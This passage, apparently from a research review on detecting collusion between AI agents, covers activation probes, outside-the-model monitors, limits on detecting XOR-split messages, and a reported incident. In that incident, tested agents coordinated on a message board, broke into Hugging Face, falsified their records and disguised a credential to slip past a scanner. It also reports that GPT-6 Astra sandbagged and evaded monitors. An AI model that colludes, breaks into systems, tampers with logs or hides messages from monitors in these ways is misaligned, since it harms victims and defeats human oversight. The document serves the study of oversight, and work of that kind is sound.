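In NARCBench, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents received an instruction to collude, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. To measure this weakness, Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with Qwen3 14B. In some of them, agents received the same instruction along with a note saying that they had decided to refuse.

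The NARCBench-style probe could not distinguish the colluders from these refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A new probe, trained with refusers among its honest examples, reached 1.00. But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the agents' context and retested the same public messages. Repeating this with code reviews and with two other models gave 0.75 to 0.80. The activations therefore partly reflected the agents' own decisions, but most of the probe's apparent success came from the instruction.

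Detection also depends on when the committee is tested. NARCBench scores a committee after its vote, and successful colluders always vote for their chosen option. Flagging every committee in which anyone votes for that option gives an AUROC of 0.99 without a probe. Before the vote, this rule detects nothing, and language models that read the discussion caught at most 25% of attempts. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had argued for the option in public, so the models had little to detect.

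To isolate the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join in. A probe trained on these choices separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. In ordinary committee runs, the probe detected 45% of collusion attempts before the vote, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

They also trained some agents to have a collusive goal without any instruction. Their probes detected these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, although the probes may have responded to some other trace of the training.

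These findings make the blackjack result harder to interpret. Rose and colleagues think that encoding and decoding signals changes how agents process text, which would explain why blackjack collusion was easy to detect. But the experimenters had told only the colluders to collude in that task too, so the probes may have detected the instruction rather than the signaling. Testing players who receive the instruction but refuse to signal would help separate the two explanations.

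Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on collusion that nobody had requested. They used an environment designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents must accept or reject each other's work. A software bug prevents the agents from sending enough information to check the work, but they sometimes accept it anyway.

This happened in 229 of 480 rounds, and an agent stated that it was coordinating with the other in only two of those. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, while three of the five did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues were not sure whether the agents had colluded deliberately or had just shown poor judgement.

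Colluders may also behave differently when they know about a monitor. Das and colleagues (2026) warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. According to Mohsin and Rahman, the probe's AUROC hardly changed, but at a fixed threshold it caught fewer of them. This would happen if the warning lowered every agent's score by the same amount, since the ranking would stay the same but fewer scores would pass the threshold.

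### Detection from outside the model

A monitor can't read activations when the agents belong to different organisations that don't share access to their models. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designed a monitor for this situation. It uses only messages, tool calls and their timing, and looks for five kinds of evidence:

- whether what an agent writes predicts the outcome, such as the winner of an auction, over many runs
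- whether swapping the agents' identities changes the pattern of outcomes
- whether the choice of words differs from that of innocent agents
- whether the timing of messages is unusual
- whether the pattern of tool calls is unusual

A classifier combines the evidence into one score. The monitor sets its threshold using runs known to be honest, so that false alarms should stay below 1% or 0.1%. Ghanem plans to test the monitor on bidding, peer review and code review, against colluders that keep changing their code to avoid detection. The study has no measured error rates yet, and Ghanem labels all figures in its results tables as placeholders.

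It does contain a proof about the limits of such monitors. If D is the divergence between innocent and colluding behaviour, measured with natural logarithms, then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(D/2).

For example, if D is 0.005, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of collusion. This limit applies to every monitor that sees the same evidence. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and the messages are independent, the gap between the limit and the false-alarm rate falls from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

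As with the prisoners' letters, the limit weakens as evidence accumulates. Over 100 independent rounds with a divergence of 0.005 each, it rises to 51%. Ghanem warns that colluders could evade a monitor that starts afresh each session by spreading a message over several sessions.

### Messages split among transcripts

None of the experiments above split a message into shares so that each transcript, taken alone, was independent of the message. Mohsin and Rahman describe the closest study, in which Makins and colleagues (July 2026) divided an attack among several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

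When two agents divide an attack into steps, such as one copying a password file and the other sending it to an outside address, each transcript contains a clue. Neither transcript would contain a clue if the agents divided a message into XOR shares instead.

Some of the proposed monitors would need changes to detect such a message. Ghanem's main test measures the mutual information between one agent's output and the outcome, on the assumption that a hidden channel will make it greater than zero. If the XOR of two agents' random-looking bits determined which of two bidders won, the test would miss the channel unless the monitor ran it on pairs of agents.

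Comparing two readers has a similar limit. If an auditor gives the receiver only one of the two transcripts, neither the receiver nor the sentinel gains anything, so the gap between them is zero even though the agents are communicating.

If the auditor gives both readers both transcripts, the receiver can recover the message. The sentinel can recover it too if it combines the bits, and the gap is then zero again, but the sentinel's own improvement would reveal the message to the auditor.

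## What recorded incidents with AI agents show

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the hidden message or told the agents to collude. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together without any such instruction and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They planned the attack in messages that anyone with access could read. They also encoded, split and sometimes encrypted files, but investigators found no sign that the agents had hidden their plans this way.

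### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a string called a flag as proof. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them left a message in a shared store of software packages, and other agents soon found it and replied.

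OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened next for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

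Most of the attackers wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, but OpenAI wasn't running that check.

### Readable messages and encoded files

The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for ideas because nothing in its target program used ("consumed") the output of the flaw. Wijk and colleagues counted about 63,000 messages that used recognisable words in this way.

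An outsider can read the words but may not know what they mean. The investigators say, for example, that they don't know what one agent meant by binding "the forge". Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This shared background can make a message clearer to another agent than to a human, even if neither agent is trying to hide anything.

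Files took up far more of the board. Each entry had to be short, so the agents cut each file into pieces, 179 on average. They usually wrote them in base64, a standard way of representing any data as ordinary characters. Base64 has no key, so anyone can decode it. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but inspected far fewer.

Someone with half the pieces of an uncompressed text file has about half the text, so these pieces were not shares in a secret-sharing scheme. Most of the files were compressed, so a piece from the middle would look random and be hard to read alone. But each piece contained information about the file, and the agents usually numbered the pieces and posted them all in the same place.

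A few files had stronger protection. The investigators listed 28 files under the type "openssl_salted", a name that suggests encryption with a password. They don't report what these files contained or whether anyone opened them.

OpenAI describes two other cases of encryption. In one, an agent encrypted a stolen 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. In the other, agents publicly posted encrypted copies of stolen credentials, which other agents later downloaded and decrypted. OpenAI doesn't say why the agents used encryption. They may have done so only to keep strangers from reading files on a public site.

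A ciphertext stored apart from its key is the closest thing in the incident to a message that needs two parts to read. Splitting the archive added no secrecy, because all five parts were in the same dataset. The agents were also careless with at least one key. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found an encrypted signing key in the software store, along with the material needed to decrypt it. Anyone on the system could read both without logging in, so a monitor searching the store could have found them too.

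The agents also used cryptography to prove who they were. Nineteen of them published keys for digital signatures after some confusion over identities on 13 July. They signed 429 messages, which remained readable because signing does not hide the text.

### How investigators reconstructed the coordination

Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which showed what each message meant in context and what the readers did next.

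This depended on having nearly all the transcripts. With an early set of about 285, OpenAI could attribute only a quarter of a sample of messages about the attack. With the full set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted each one, and identified the likely author for nearly all the rest.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

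Hundreds of transcripts mentioned the board or the attack, so the information that the agents were cooperating was highly redundant. A monitor that read one transcript at a time could have detected the plot, but reconstructing it required combining the records.

People at OpenAI had seen signs of this behaviour weeks earlier. OpenAI says agents began leaving one another notes in the software store in May, and that an internal team noticed by about 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using the store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI replaced the store in early July after an outage, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the message board's significance. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face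 breach* (2026), called these and other missed signals a failure to act.

People could therefore have read the channel, but either nobody did or those who did didn't act on it. OpenAI later searched the reasoning that models had written during training and found other improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool.

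### What the agents tried to conceal

The agents tried to deceive the scorer they imagined. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, agents made the recorded result of a command differ from what had happened. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, although more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

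The agents described these efforts openly in their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A search found no evidence that agents manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues weren't sure why the agents ignored the risk of scorers reading their reasoning, but suggested that training might have taught them not to worry about it.

Attempts to deceive people were rarer and simpler. Some agents gave malicious changes to Hugging Face's files harmless descriptions, such as "isolated diagnostics".

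In one case, an automated scanner rejected a file because it contained a stolen credential, and the agent decided to disguise part of the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. This shows that an agent may encode information when a monitor blocks it. But the scanner was a simple filter, and the agent spelled out its plan in its reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning

Overseers can't count on future models to be so open. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report, which defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's written reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. Monitorability fell even in tests where nobody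 encouraged the model to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

In other tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid its monitors. The model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection when asked to carry out sabotage. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on this measure and Sol scored 16.1%.

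OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The idea is that a model has to write down its working to solve a hard problem, and a monitor will see that working unless the model can disguise it.

One weakness in this argument is that failing to find steganography doesn't show that the model is incapable of it. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the system card, calls the card's claims that the model lacks this ability unjustified.

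Second, the model may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which part of the reasoning is not expressed in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues responded that they had limited its use and that the original news report had caused undue alarm. A model that can work out more internally can do harder tasks without leaving readable reasoning.

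Leaving a plan out of the text is also different from encoding it there. If Astra omits a plan completely, even a reader with a key can learn nothing about it from the text. Comparing what two readers gain from the text, as Anwar and colleagues did, would give a gap of zero. The plan might still be detectable in the model's activations, but not by a monitor that reads only text.

Some evidence suggests that Astra is less inclined to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of this difference could be due to Astra revealing less in that reasoning.

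### How much a failed search can show

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a set of records contains split messages, then searches the records and finds none. How far the overseer should lower that estimate depends on how likely the search was to find such messages if they were there:

| Chance that the search would find them | Probability that they exist after a failed search |
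|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% |

The last row applies to a search that sees only well-made XOR shares of unpredictable messages, which look like random noise.

Random-looking data would not have stood out on the Hugging Face attackers' board, where most entries were fragments of compressed files. Of the 1.2 million entries the investigators examined, 428,803 belonged to files they couldn't fully decode and 81,751 were left uncategorised, which together make up 43%. Nearly all of these were probably ordinary pieces of damaged or cut-short files, but a share of a split secret would have looked much the same. Even the signatures could have contained hidden messages, since Simmons showed that authentication codes can carry them. The investigators tested whether the signatures were valid, which wouldn't reveal such messages.

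The transcripts are better evidence. To use secret sharing, one agent has to create the shares and another has to know which ones to combine. Both steps would probably leave traces in the agents' commands or reasoning, and these agents wrote openly about cheating, stealing credentials and falsifying records. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

But the investigators searched for broad kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or communicating elsewhere, and not specifically for split messages. Their AI classifiers also missed some cases of tampering that the investigators later found by other means. Nobody has measured how likely such a search is to find secret sharing. Researchers could estimate this by planting artificial shares in similar records, along with the commands that created them, and counting how many a search recovers.

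The agents also had little reason to go to this trouble. Nobody was stopping them from using the board, so they could plan the attack in plain text. When they did want to conceal something, they seemed to think a misleading description or a falsified record was enough. They had the skill to encrypt files and sign messages, so their choice of plain text suggests they saw no need for secrecy. This makes it less likely that they were also using secret sharing, which takes more work and is easier to get wrong.

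The same reasoning is less reassuring when agents know someone is reading their messages. Astra's results suggest that a model under pressure can often evade a monitor just by writing less. That may be enough for a single model with a simple plan, but agents that need to coordinate have to exchange messages. Hidden messages become more useful if overseers read every message and block the suspicious ones, a situation the Hugging Face agents never faced.
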